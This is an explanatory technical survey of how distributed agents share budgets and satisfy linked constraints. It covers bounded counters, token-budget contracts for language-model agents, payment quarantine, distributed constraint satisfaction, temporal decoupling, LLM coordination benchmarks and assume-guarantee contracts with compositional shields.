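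The counter also has to be safe while the replicas have different information. Only replica 0 can change the records of what it has used or given away, so its copy of those records is always up to date. Its copy may not yet include rights that another replica has given it. Its estimate of its own rights can therefore be too low but never too high, so at worst it refuses a sale it could have made.

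Balegas and his co-authors built the Bounded Counter on the Riak database and compared it with two alternatives. The first coordinated every update between replicas, which also enforces the limit but made updates considerably slower for all clients except those near the coordinating site. Such coordination can add hundreds of milliseconds between distant data centres. The second let replicas update freely and enforced no limit. A version of the Bounded Counter that grouped several writes together handled more updates per second than the second alternative, with only slightly longer delays.

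These gains depend on replicas usually having enough rights. A replica that runs out must refuse the update or request more rights from another replica, which brings back the delay. When many clients used the same counter, the version of the program that ran on the clients performed poorly, while a version that ran on the servers kept up.

### Token budgets for AI agents

AI agents built on language models cost money whenever they call a model, because providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word). An agent can start other agents and give them some of its budget.

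*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which such systems spent more than their users intended. The worst case cost one user about $2,150. Khan found the cases by searching the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop". Khan chose projects that offered a budget setting or had complaints about costs, so the collection shows that the problem occurs in independent projects, but it can't show how often.

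Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, mention a larger loss, in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars. They propose giving each agent a contract that states its task, its tools, its deadline and how much of each resource it may use. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it gives its sub-agents must add up to no more than its own.

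One suggestion is to hold 10 to 15 per cent of the budget in a common pool, and to return whatever a sub-agent hasn't used to that pool when it finishes. For example, a coordinator with 100,000 tokens could keep 10,000 and give three sub-agents 30,000 each. If the first finishes after using 18,000, the pool grows to 22,000, which the coordinator can offer to the other two.

This rule controls how much the agents receive, but it controls how much they use only if each agent stops at its budget. Language models make that difficult because the exact length of an answer isn't known until it has been written, and providers generally report the number of tokens only after the call ends. Ye and Tan therefore check the budget between calls, so their monitor can prevent an agent's next call but can't stop the current one from going over. They also tell the agents how much budget remains, though an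 agent may ignore this.

Ye and Tan tested the delegation rule on 50 research topics. A researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked one after another with at most 100,000 tokens between them. Ye and Tan report no conservation violations, yet one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. This is possible because they counted violations by the budgets handed out, which never exceeded the total. Elsewhere in the paper, they define conservation as a limit on what the agents consume. The excess of 16,000 tokens is more than the largest reserve they recommend for a budget of that size. If the other two agents had received the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the group would have consumed 116,000.

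Their largest saving came from an experiment with 70 programming problems, in which one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for changes. The agents attempted each problem once with a contract and once without. With the contract, they had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of changes and regular updates on what remained. Without it, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. They used an average of 3,461 tokens with the contract and 34,606 without, a reduction of 90 per cent. They solved 52.9 per cent of the problems with the contract and 60.0 per cent without. This difference of five problems could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

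Because the two groups had different limits on rounds, the experiment can't isolate the token budget's effect. The budget seems never to have stopped an agent. The runs with contracts had a reported variance of 10.1 million, which means a standard deviation of about 3,180 tokens. None of 70 values can be more than 8.3 standard deviations from their average, so no run can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The saving must have come from something else in the contract, such as the limit on rounds, the limit of six model calls or the information about the remaining budget.

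### Reserving the cost before the call

An agent can stay within its budget if, before each call, it sets aside the most that the call could cost. Khan wrote a software library that estimates this maximum, refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small, and afterwards returns what the call didn't use. In 160 test sessions with real models, it never exceeded the cap or wrongly refused a call.

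However, the library's cautious default ties up money by reserving four to six times what the calls actually cost. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds one to two seconds to each call. The method is also less reliable for reasoning models, because providers charge for the hidden text these models write before they answer, and the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

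Reservations can still fail if a parent agent hands the same budget to several sub-agents at once. Each may check the balance before the others deduct from it, and then all of them spend it. Khan found this mistake in 11 of the collected cases. In tests, a simple Python program with the mistake exceeded its cap in all 30 runs. Khan's library never did, and neither did a Python counter that locked the balance correctly. The library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject any program that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away. The library's advantage over the locked counter is that a programmer can't forget the lock. For a single agent, where no such race can occur, a four-line Python counter kept to the cap just as well.

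A system can also check how a budget is divided before any agent starts. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, require that an agent's own use plus the budgets of its sub-agents fit within the agent's budget. They check this separately for six resources, including tokens, time and rounds of work.

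The proof starts with the agents that have no sub-agents, each of which uses no more than its own budget. For an agent one level up, the sub-agents stay within their budgets, and those budgets plus the agent's own use fit within its budget, so the group's total use does too. Repeating this step up to the first agent shows that all the agents together stay within its budget.

In their example, a coordinator has 500,000 tokens and 30 rounds. It gives a researcher 100,000 tokens and 15 rounds, a coder 50,000 tokens and 10 rounds, and a tester 10,000 tokens and 5 rounds. This leaves 340,000 tokens for its own work but no rounds, so the division is valid only if the coordinator uses no rounds itself.

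The check can't make an agent keep to its budget. The proof assumes that every agent does, and that each tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget, known in advance. If an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens uses 56,000, the first step of the proof fails, and so does every step that depends on it. If the amounts vary at random, the guarantee covers only the expected total. Talluri and colleagues tested their system on simplified substitutes for the standard coding tests, so their results show that the checks are fast but not how well the budgets work in practice.

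### A payment that completes after its refund

Returning budget is safe only if it is actually unused. Zhu and Wang describe how this can go wrong even when every division of the budget is correct. A user allows a coordinator to make two payments, and the coordinator assigns one to each of two workers, A and B.

| Event | Payments the records still allow | Payments actually made |
|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 |
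| B makes a payment | 1 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit and sends a payment request, but no reply arrives | 0 | 1 |
| The coordinator gives up on A and refunds its unit | 1 | 1 |
| B receives the refunded unit and makes another payment | 0 | 2 |
| A's original payment completes | 0 | 3 |

The coordinator can't avoid this by waiting longer before the refund, because it can't tell why no reply has arrived. The payment service may never have received A's request, in which case a refund is safe, or it may have received the request and the payment or the reply is slow.

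The unique keys that many payment systems attach to requests wouldn't prevent the extra payment here. They stop a request that is sent twice from causing two payments, but A's payment and B's second payment are different requests with different keys. Cancelling one of them later might recover the money, but the workers would still have made three payments when the user allowed two.

### Keeping uncertain units out of use

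Zhu and Wang treat a unit as used for as long as its payment might still happen. They record every unit in exactly one of six categories: available, in transit between agents, reserved, quarantined, spent or written off. The six amounts always add up to the original budget.

When A wants to pay, a unit in its records moves from available to reserved, then to quarantine before the request goes out. It can leave quarantine in three ways. If a signed receipt arrives, the amount charged moves to spent and any remainder becomes available again. If signed proof arrives that the payment didn't happen and never will, the whole unit becomes available again. If neither arrives, an operator can write the unit off for good. The unit never leaves quarantine just because time has passed. In the example above, A's unit would therefore stay in quarantine, B would have nothing to spend, and there would be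 no third payment.

The quarantine has to come before the request. If A's computer crashes between the two, a unit remains in quarantine although A never asked for the payment. The opposite order would be worse, because a crash after the request could leave a payment that no record accounts for.

To prove that a payment will never happen, the coordinator must first instruct the gateway, the program that passes requests to the payment service, to reject any new request from the old worker. Zhu and Wang call this a fence. If the gateway has no record of accepting the request before the fence was in place, the payment can't happen later. The fence doesn't cancel a request that the gateway has already accepted. Asking the payment service whether it has received the request isn't enough, because the request could still be on its way.

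Transfers between agents follow the same principle. While units are in transit, neither agent may spend them. A single record shows whether the receiver has accepted the transfer or the giver has cancelled it, and neither outcome can change later. The department whose message about 10 units went missing can therefore reclaim them, but only once it is certain that the other department can no longer accept them.

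Each unit also has its own identity, which prevents double counting when agents pool their budgets. If two agents both point a third agent to the same 10 units, adding the two figures would give it 20, but the merger fails because the records show that both sets of units are the same.

The guarantee depends on nine assumptions, several of them demanding. Every payment must go through the gateway, because an agent with its own password for the payment service could bypass it. The gateway must recognise repeated requests, prevent any charge above the reserved amount and report accurate, final outcomes. Records must survive crashes. No record-keeping can guarantee the cap if a provider reveals the cost only afterwards and can charge more than the reserved amount. The same problem arises with model calls of unknown length. The proof covers each budget separately, so a user who accidentally issues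 two budgets for the same money can still overspend.

Zhu and Wang checked a small model with two units and two agents by computer. They found no violation in any of its 16,592 possible states, but quickly found one when they allowed refunds after a timeout. They also ran a prototype through ten scenarios and killed its processes nine times mid-operation, again without a violation. The prototype didn't transfer units between separate databases or merge budgets, so these parts of the method are supported by proofs and small models but haven't been tested in running software.

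### Why a broken connection limits what agents can share

Zhu and Wang prove that if two agents must be able to act while disconnected, they cannot share a unit without deciding in advance who owns it. Suppose agents P and Q both know that one unit remains and that it belongs to neither, and then the connection between them fails. It seems reasonable to require that whichever agent receives a request can spend the unit without waiting, and that the agents never both spend it.

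If only P or only Q receives a request, that agent must approve it. If both receive requests, each has the same information as when it alone receives one, so both approve and spend the same unit twice. Better software can't prevent this, because it would have to act on the same information. Tossing coins can't either, because the tosses that lead P to approve when alone and those that lead Q to approve when alone could occur together.

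The agents can avoid the contradiction only by giving up one of the requirements. They can assign the unit to P before the connection fails, but Q must then refuse a request even if P never uses the unit. While the connection is down, movable quotas work like fixed ones. If replica 0 in the Bounded Counter loses contact with 5 rights left, it can subtract 5 and must then refuse further requests, although the other two replicas still hold 15. Zhu and Wang suggest reducing such refusals by allocating units according to expected demand, keeping small reserves in several places and moving units before a planned disconnection. An agent that underestimates its needs must still wait until it can reach the others.

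## How do agents satisfy constraints that link their choices to one another's?

If two neighbouring radio transmitters must not use the same channel, whether one may use channel 1 depends on what the other has chosen. There is no total to divide into quotas. Computer scientists describe such cases as distributed constraint satisfaction problems, which consist of variables x₁, …, xₙ, each with a finite list of possible values, and constraints on which combinations of values are allowed. Each variable belongs to an agent, who sets its value. In the simplest version, every agent has one variable, every constraint links two agents, and each agent knows only the constraints on its own variable. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold.

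*The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, 1998) gives two reasons against having the agents send everything they know to a leader who would solve the problem alone. An agent may store its constraints in a form that takes a lot of work to translate for others, and people may not want the programs that act as their secretaries to pass on everything.

A standard example is graph colouring, in which each agent picks a colour and linked agents must pick different ones. The colours can stand for radio channels or time slots on a shared machine. In the related problem of distributed constraint optimisation, combinations of values carry penalties, and the agents try to minimise the total.

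### Asynchronous backtracking, message by message

Yokoo and his co-authors solve these problems with a method called asynchronous backtracking. In their smallest example, restated here with colours, agent 3 must choose a different colour from agents 1 and 2, which have no constraint between them. Agents 1 and 3 can choose red or blue, but agent 2 can only choose blue.

The agents have a fixed order of priority, here by number. Each picks a colour and reports it to the linked agents below it, who must fit in. An agent that can't fit in sends an objection, known as a nogood, which lists choices that cannot all stand. The objection goes to the lowest-priority agent on that list. Suppose agent 1 starts with red and agent 2 with blue:

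1. Agents 1 and 2 report their colours to agent 3.
2. Agent 3 has no colour that differs from both. It sends agent 2 an objection to the combination of red for agent 1 and blue for agent 2.
3. Agent 2 has never needed to know agent 1's colour. It asks agent 1 to report it from now on, and agent 1 replies that it is red.
4. Agent 2 has no alternative to blue, so it sends agent 1 an objection to red.
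5. Agent 1 changes to blue and reports this to agents 2 and 3.
6. Agent 3 takes red, which differs from both, and nobody objects.

All the agents can act at once, so the choices listed in an objection may have changed by the time it arrives. The receiver therefore checks the list against the current choices and ignores the objection if they no longer match.

The method finds a solution if there is one and otherwise reports that none exists, provided that every message eventually arrives and that messages between any two agents arrive in the order sent. The argument that it always finishes starts with agent 1. Every objection agent 1 receives concerns only agent 1's own colour, so each one rules out a colour for good. If agent 1 runs out of colours, the problem has no solution. Otherwise it settles on one. Once all the agents above agent k have settled, objections rule out agent k's colours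 one by one in the same way. If agent k ran out, it would object to an agent above it, and that agent would have to change, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. So agent k settles too.

Agents that stop receiving messages can't conclude that they have finished, because another objection may be on its way. Yokoo and colleagues leave this to a separate algorithm that detects when all activity has stopped. Until the algorithm detects this, no agent can treat its colour as final.

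In the worst case, the time needed to solve the problem grows exponentially with the number of agents. Constraint satisfaction is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. If 20 agents each choose one of three colours, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

The time also depends heavily on early choices. Yokoo and colleagues tested a fixed order of priority on requests for circuits in a Japanese telephone network, with ten agents choosing among 50 candidates each. Even when agents preferred the values that caused the fewest conflicts, only 63 of 100 trials finished within 1,000 rounds, and those 63 took 92.8 rounds on average. A bad choice by a high-priority agent takes a long time to undo because it stands until the agents below have tried every alternative. In an improved version, an agent that can't find an acceptable value moves to the top of the order, so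 the others must fit in with it. This version solved problems with up to 1,000 agents that the original couldn't solve in a reasonable time. Its worst-case running time is still exponential, and the agents may also have to store exponentially many objections.

### When every pair can agree but the group cannot

The three agents could have avoided the wrong guess by comparing their lists first. Agent 2 can only be blue, so agent 3 can remove blue from its list. That leaves agent 3 with red, so agent 1 can remove red. The lists now contain only the solution. Lists are arc-consistent when every remaining value is compatible with at least one value on each linked agent's list.

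Eugene Freuder proved in 1982 that agents with arc-consistent lists can find a solution without ever revising a choice, provided that no list is empty and the links between agents form a tree, meaning that they contain no cycles. One agent takes any value on its list, its neighbours take values compatible with that one, and their neighbours do the same in turn. Because there are no cycles, each agent after the first has exactly one neighbour that chose before it, and arc consistency guarantees a value compatible with that neighbour's choice.

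This also takes little computation, because for this purpose the agents need to prune their lists only once, from the ends of the tree towards the agent that will choose first. With n agents and d values each, pruning takes at most d² comparisons on each of the n − 1 links, or 171 in total for 20 agents with three colours.

However, the pruned lists aren't a sound split, because they keep any value that fits at least one choice by a neighbour, as do the generous lists for two agents with one forbidden pair. The agents therefore still have to choose in turn and report their choices.

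Now suppose three agents form a triangle, and each must choose red or blue and differ from both others. The lists are arc-consistent, because across every link red can be paired with blue and blue with red. But there is no solution, because two of the three agents must share a colour. If agent 1 takes red and agent 2 takes blue, agent 3 must be blue to differ from agent 1 and red to differ from agent 2. Freuder's argument fails here because a cycle can leave an agent with two neighbours that have already chosen.

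Some problems with cycles have solutions. For example, four agents in a ring can alternate between red and blue. But the pairwise check gives the same result for the ring as for the triangle, so the agents can't use it to determine whether a solution exists.

Having more values to choose from doesn't remove the problem. *The Complexity of Reasoning with Global Constraints* (2009) considers two groups of variables that must have no value in common. Suppose the first group has two agents, with the lists {1,2} and {3,4}, and the second has four, with the lists {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}. For each value an agent could choose, every list in the other group contains a compatible value. But whichever two values the first group chooses, one agent in the second group has only those two on its list, so it has nothing left to choose. Deciding whether such a problem has a solution is NP-complete.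 Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, the constraint can't be broken into parts so that quick checks on the parts always determine whether a solution exists.

### Why "all different" resists small decompositions

A requirement that n agents all take different values can be split into n(n − 1)/2 smaller ones, each requiring one pair of agents to differ. The two versions allow exactly the same combinations of values.

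However, the pairwise version makes it harder to see what the requirement implies. Suppose three agents need different time slots on a machine. Agents 1 and 2 can each use only slots 1 and 3, while agent 3 can use slots 1, 2 and 3. Agents 1 and 2 will occupy slots 1 and 3, so agent 3 must take slot 2. But pairwise checks don't rule out slots 1 and 3 for agent 3. If agent 3 took slot 1, for example, agent 1 could take slot 3, and so could agent 2. Each check compares agent 3 with only one other agent, so neither check detects that agents 1 and 2 would both need slot 3.

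Fast algorithms can process all the lists together and remove every value that belongs to no solution. They treat the task as a matching problem, searching for a way to give each agent its own slot. Bessiere, Katsirelos and colleagues (2009), in *Circuit Complexity and Decompositions of Global Constraints*, asked whether a collection of simple constraints could do the same job.

They considered decompositions into clauses, which are statements joined by "or", such as "agent 1 is in slot 1 or agent 1 is in slot 3". The only reasoning allowed is unit propagation, which infers that the last statement in a clause is true when all the others are false. A decomposition may add auxiliary variables to record intermediate results. They proved that if unit propagation on a decomposition of "all different" removes every impossible value, the size of the decomposition grows faster than any polynomial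 in the size of the problem.

The proof turns decompositions into monotone circuits, which are networks of only "and" and "or" gates. As values disappear from the lists, unit propagation rules out more possibilities and never restores one, so a layer of these gates can reproduce each round of propagation. A small decomposition would yield a small monotone circuit that decides whether a complete matching exists, but Alexander Razborov proved in 1985 that no such circuit is small.

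The theorem also covers decompositions into constraints that each involve at most a fixed number of variables and list their allowed combinations. It doesn't rule out the pairwise version, which is small and correct but misses some implications. It also doesn't rule out fast matching algorithms, because they work on the whole constraint at once, or agents that find a solution by exchanging messages.

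Small decompositions can also achieve somewhat weaker reasoning. *Decompositions of All Different, Global Cardinality and Related Constraints* (2009) breaks "all different" into simple arithmetic constraints that treat some or all of the lists as unbroken ranges. These constraints are enough to show, for example, that two agents limited to slots 1 and 2 will fill both. But they miss the case above, because treating the lists of agents 1 and 2 as the whole range from 1 to 3 would let one of them use slot 2 and leave slot 1 or 3 for agent 3. This weakness matters when many agents share many slots and nobody sees all the lists. With only a handful of agents, even a decomposition of exponential size may be manageable.

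### Obligations that last until the problem changes

Once the agents find a solution, each has a local obligation to keep its assigned value. Together, these obligations form a sound split, but one of the least permissive kind, because their product set contains only one joint behaviour. The agents need no further messages unless the problem changes.

In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 end up blue and agent 3 red. Suppose new equipment limits agent 2 to red. Agent 3 must then become blue, which forces agent 1 to become red. All three obligations have changed, even though agents 1 and 2 share no constraint. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016), a survey of the field, describes Support Based Distributed Optimization, an algorithm for problems that change over time. It can require the full worst-case amount of work again after each change.

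Agents can absorb some changes by themselves if their obligations allow a range of values. For schedules, Luke Hunsberger defined the temporal decoupling problem in 2002, which is to tighten each agent's schedule until the agents can choose their times separately and still meet every constraint between them.

Suppose agent A may end a job between minute 0 and minute 40, agent B may start the next one between minute 10 and minute 50, and B must start at least 10 minutes after A ends. If A must end by minute 20 and B must start no earlier than minute 30, the gap is always long enough, and they don't have to talk. But A may no longer end at minute 25, even if B wasn't going to start until minute 45.

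We can measure the loss by plotting A's end time against B's start time. The valid pairs cover an area of 800. If A must end by minute c and B may start from minute c + 10, the remaining pairs cover c(40 − c). This area peaks at 400 when c = 20, so even the best decoupling discards half the valid schedules. The constraint on A and B is equivalent to a cap, since the minutes by which A ends after minute 0 plus those by which B starts before minute 50 may total at most 40. Splitting a cap into two equal quotas therefore loses the same share.

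*Distributed Reasoning for Multiagent Simple Temporal Problems* (Boerkoel and Durfee, 2013) gives an algorithm that lets agents compute a decoupling among themselves. In its example, Ann and Bill spend an hour together, after which Ann does physiotherapy for at least 90 minutes. She needs a therapy plan from her doctor, Chris, who takes at least 90 minutes to write it and gives a lecture at 10:00. Everything must happen between 8:00 and 12:00. The agents first work out the possible times, then fix each shared time in turn at the midpoint of its remaining range, and finally loosen these fixed times as far as they can.

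| Shared time | Possible range | Fixed at | After loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bill meet | 8:00–9:30 | 8:45 | 8:45 |
| Ann starts therapy | 9:30–10:30 | 10:08 | 10:00–10:30 |
| Chris finishes the plan | 9:30–10:00 | 9:45 | 9:30–10:00 |

Chris keeps her whole range and Ann keeps half of hers. The meeting stays fixed at 8:45 because two people who choose their arrival times separately can be sure of arriving together only if each has a single time available. If Chris's bus is a minute late, she can adjust her own schedule without telling anyone, but if it is more than half an hour late, the agents have to compute a new decoupling.

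The algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a decoupling whenever a valid schedule exists. This is possible because the order of the activities is already settled wherever it matters. In *Decoupling the Multiagent Disjunctive Temporal Problem*, also from 2013, Boerkoel and Durfee extend the approach to problems with either-or constraints, such as one job having to come before or after another. Decoupling was up to orders of magnitude faster than computing all the solutions, and its advantage was greatest when the agents' schedules were closely linked. How much flexibility was lost also depended on how closely the schedules were linked.

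### Does decoupling have to cost flexibility?

Wilson, Klos and colleagues prove in *Flexibility and Decoupling in the Simple Temporal Problem* that an optimal decoupling loses no flexibility. This seems to contradict the loss described above, but the result depends on how they measure flexibility.

The simplest measure of scheduling freedom adds up the ranges of possible times for all the events, but Wilson and his co-authors show that this overstates that freedom. If three events can each happen at any time from 0 to 5, the total is 15. Requiring them to happen in order leaves less freedom, but the total is still 15 because each event can be anywhere from 0 to 5 in some valid schedule. They therefore count only ranges within which each event's time can be set independently of the others. For the ordered events, these ranges can overlap only at their ends, so they add up to at most 5.

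This measure already excludes the freedom that decoupling removes. In the example of A and B, the independent ranges add up to at most 40 minutes before decoupling and to 40 afterwards, 20 for each agent. By this measure nothing is lost, even though half the valid schedules are gone. The total would also be 40 if A had to end exactly at minute 0 and B could start at any time from minute 10 to minute 50, so the measure rates that arrangement as equally good. The theorem is useful because it shows that dividing events among agents sacrifices no more freedom than giving every event its own range, but it leaves open whether agents who can talk would gain by doing so.

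Agents can keep more valid schedules if some of them continue to communicate. *Distributing the Control of a Temporal Network among Multiple Agents* (Hunsberger, 2003) describes an arrangement in which one agent's part of the schedule still depends on the rest, so the whole schedule is less constrained. For example, if B waits to hear when A has ended, A can use its full range of times and no valid schedule is lost. But B can't commit to a time until A's message arrives.

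### Can language models coordinate by talking?

The algorithms above specify exactly which messages each agent sends. Agents built on language models can instead exchange ordinary text, but they have to agree on a method themselves. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on graph colouring and four other coordination problems.

Each agent was a copy of the same model and could exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. All the agents wrote at the same time and saw the replies in the next round. The main test used 27 networks with 4, 8 or 16 agents. For colouring, the agents had four, five or six rounds respectively, and then each had to name its colour. A run counted as solved only if every agent's answer fitted.

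The number of colours was always one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent had. An agent therefore always has a free colour, whatever its neighbours choose, and with asynchronous backtracking nobody would ever need to object. (That method could need more than six rounds, though, if the agents had to wait for one another in a long chain.)

| Model | Colouring | Forming pairs | Agreeing on 0 or 1 |
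|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 75% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 55% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 36% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 12% | 99% |

Agreeing on a number is probably easy for identical agents because they tend to have the same default. If they all answer 1, they succeed without any discussion. In graph colouring, a shared default makes neighbours choose the same colour, which violates the constraint, so the agents have to find some way to differ.

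Success generally fell as the networks grew from 4 to 16 agents. In a further test with 20 to 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate declined steadily and was close to zero on every task at 100 agents. The strict scoring explains part of this. If each agent independently had a 95 per cent chance of giving a fitting answer, the success rate would be 81 per cent for a group of 4, 44 per cent for 16 and less than 1 per cent for 100. The decline therefore doesn't show that individual agents got much worse in larger groups.

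In the transcripts, some groups failed to coordinate because they agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours what it was. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network, though some noticed clashes between other agents and helped to resolve them. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

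## How can one agent's obligation rest on what another agent promises?

In the scheduling example, B may start at minute 30 without asking because A has promised to end by minute 20. Without that promise, A might end as late as minute 40, and B would have to wait until minute 50, its latest possible start, to be sure of the ten-minute gap. Many obligations are like B's in that an agent can meet them only if another agent keeps a promise, so anyone who writes down such an obligation has to write down the promise too.

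Computer scientists write a conditional obligation as a triple, ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩. C is a component, meaning any part of a system with behaviour of its own, such as an agent, a program or a car. A is what C may assume about its surroundings, and G is what it then guarantees. The triple holds if, in any system that contains C, every trace that satisfies A also satisfies G. If C needs no assumption, ⊤, for "true", replaces A.

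Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy applied this reasoning in 1981 to processes that send one another messages, and Cliff Jones applied it in 1983 to programs that share variables. In Jones's method, a "rely" condition limits the changes other programs may make to the variables, and a "guarantee" condition limits the program's own changes. Amir Pnueli introduced the triple in 1985, with A and G written in temporal logic, a language for claims about what always or eventually happens.

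### How promises chain together

Suppose a research agent sends questions to a database, and every question should get an answer within a second. The database can manage this as long as no more than five questions arrive per minute, and the research agent is the only one that sends any. Two triples describe the arrangement:

⟨⊤⟩ research agent ⟨at most five questions a minute⟩

⟨at most five questions a minute⟩ database ⟨every answer within a second⟩

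To prove that the two together meet the requirement, call the research agent C₁, the database C₂, the limit on questions G₁ and the requirement on answers φ. Let T(C) be the set of traces of the whole system that C's own behaviour allows. When C₁ and C₂ run together, every trace lies in both T(C₁) and T(C₂). By the first triple, every trace in T(C₁) satisfies G₁. By the second, every trace in T(C₂) that satisfies G₁ also satisfies φ. Every trace of the combined system therefore satisfies G₁, and hence φ.

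The same step, repeated, gives the sequential rule for n components. If

⟨⊤⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, …, ⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩

all hold, the components together satisfy φ without any assumption.

Each promise in the chain has to be one that the agent making it can keep and the agent relying on it can use. The research agent would find "at most ten questions a minute" easier to keep, but the database couldn't use it. The proof also depends on the order of the components. C₁ relies on no other component, and each later one relies only on something already established. If two components relied on each other, neither promise could be established first, so circular dependencies need a different argument.

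### Why a car can't keep its distance alone

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, use this kind of reasoning to build shields for a simulated line of ten cars. Car 1 is at the back and car 10 leads. The leader changes speed at random, and each of the other nine cars has its own agent as driver. Once a second, each agent chooses to speed up by 2 metres per second, slow down by 2 or hold its speed. It sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two cars. The global constraint is that every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

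The obvious local obligation is for each car to keep its distance from the car ahead. If all nine agents did so, the global constraint would hold, because each gap is the responsibility of one of them. But only car 1 can be sure of meeting this obligation. Car 4 might hit car 5 from behind, and in the simulation a crash brings both cars to a permanent halt. Car 5 then can't get out of the way if car 6 reverses, or follow if car 6 drives on. Car 5 has no certain way to prevent this, so no local shield exists for it. Showing car 5 the gap behind it wouldn't help, because car 4 controls that gap.

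Car 4 is already obliged to keep its distance from car 5, so car 5 may assume that nobody will hit it from behind. Car 1 has nobody behind it, so it assumes nothing. Car 2 relies on car 1, car 3 relies on cars 1 and 2, and so on up the line. Brorholt and his co-authors point out that human drivers think the same way.

To compute the shield for car i, a program takes a model of the system and deletes the moves by which cars 1 to i − 1 could break their promises. It then reduces the model to what car i can observe and computes an ordinary shield for what is left. The shields that the other cars use forbid at least the moves that the program deleted. The real system can therefore do nothing that the model couldn't, so a shield that is safe in the model is also safe in the system. The cars agree on who is responsible for what before they set off and don't communicate while driving.

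Computing local shields took much less time than computing a central one. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for only three cars, with a maximum gap of 200 metres, because it was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use copies of it because the cars are identical.

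Agents sometimes have to promise more than the global constraint requires. In a second simulation, ten units of a chemical plant pass material to one another, and units 9 and 10 supply customers. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10 must not run dry. Unit 9 can't guarantee this alone, because the customer may take more than unit 9's one outside supplier delivers. Every unit therefore promises not to run dry, although the global constraint requires this only of units 9 and 10. This rules out some harmless behaviour, such as letting unit 1 empty while the others have plenty, but the shields took less than a second to compute.

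Promises also make learning easier. The nine agents had to learn to drive close together, and were scored on the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better. Once no car can hit the one ahead, what happens to a car depends only on the cars in front of it, so the agents can learn one at a time from front to back. Agents trained this way scored 26,435. Choosing at random among the permitted actions scored 71,871, and a single policy driving all nine cars did only slightly better than random choice.

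Brorholt and colleagues also tried MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents together, without shields but with a penalty for unsafe states. Its best run had a cost of only 16,854, but the cars in that run drove so close together that they risked crashing. Penalties pushed the cost of many other runs above 100,000. Some of the difference between 16,854 and 26,435 therefore comes from keeping the cars safe, though the learning methods also differ.

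### Contracts as sets of behaviours

The triples above describe particular components. Engineers often want to agree on the promises before anyone has built the components, so they need contracts that are defined independently of any particular component. *Contracts for System Design* (Albert Benveniste and co-authors, 2018) develops an algebra for such contracts. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) restates the parts that are relevant here.

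Let M be the set of all joint behaviours. A contract is a pair (A, G) of subsets of M. A component meets the contract if every behaviour of the component that lies in A also lies in G. The contract does not restrict behaviours outside A, so adding them all to G does not change which components meet it. This step, called saturation, replaces G with G ∪ (M \ A), where M \ A is the set of behaviours in M that are not in A. The next two definitions assume saturated contracts.

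One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G. A component that meets the stricter contract can replace one that met the original, and nobody who relied on the original contract has to check anything again.

The composition of two contracts describes what a system guarantees when each of its two components meets its own contract:

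G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (M \ G)

Both guarantees hold, so G is their intersection. The surroundings have to satisfy both assumptions, but only for behaviours in G. A behaviour outside G violates at least one of the two contracts, so it can't occur while both components meet theirs, and the surroundings don't need to rule it out. One component's guarantee can therefore satisfy another's assumption.

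Suppose two agents each use 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, with a cap of 3 on the total. The cap allows 10 of the 16 joint behaviours. Agent 2 promises to use at most 1 unit and assumes nothing. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 uses at most 1 unit and guarantees that the total is at most 3. In the table, the pair (3,1) means agent 1 uses 3 units and agent 2 uses 1.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee after saturation |
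|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 uses at most 1 (8 pairs) | Every pair except (3,1) (15 pairs) |
| Agent 2 | None (all 16 pairs) | Agent 2 uses at most 1 (8 pairs) |
| Composition | None (all 16 pairs) | Agent 2 uses at most 1, and the pair is not (3,1) (7 pairs) |

The composition has no assumptions, because agent 2's promise covers what agent 1 assumed. All seven remaining pairs respect the cap, so the composition refines the contract that assumes nothing and guarantees a total of at most 3.

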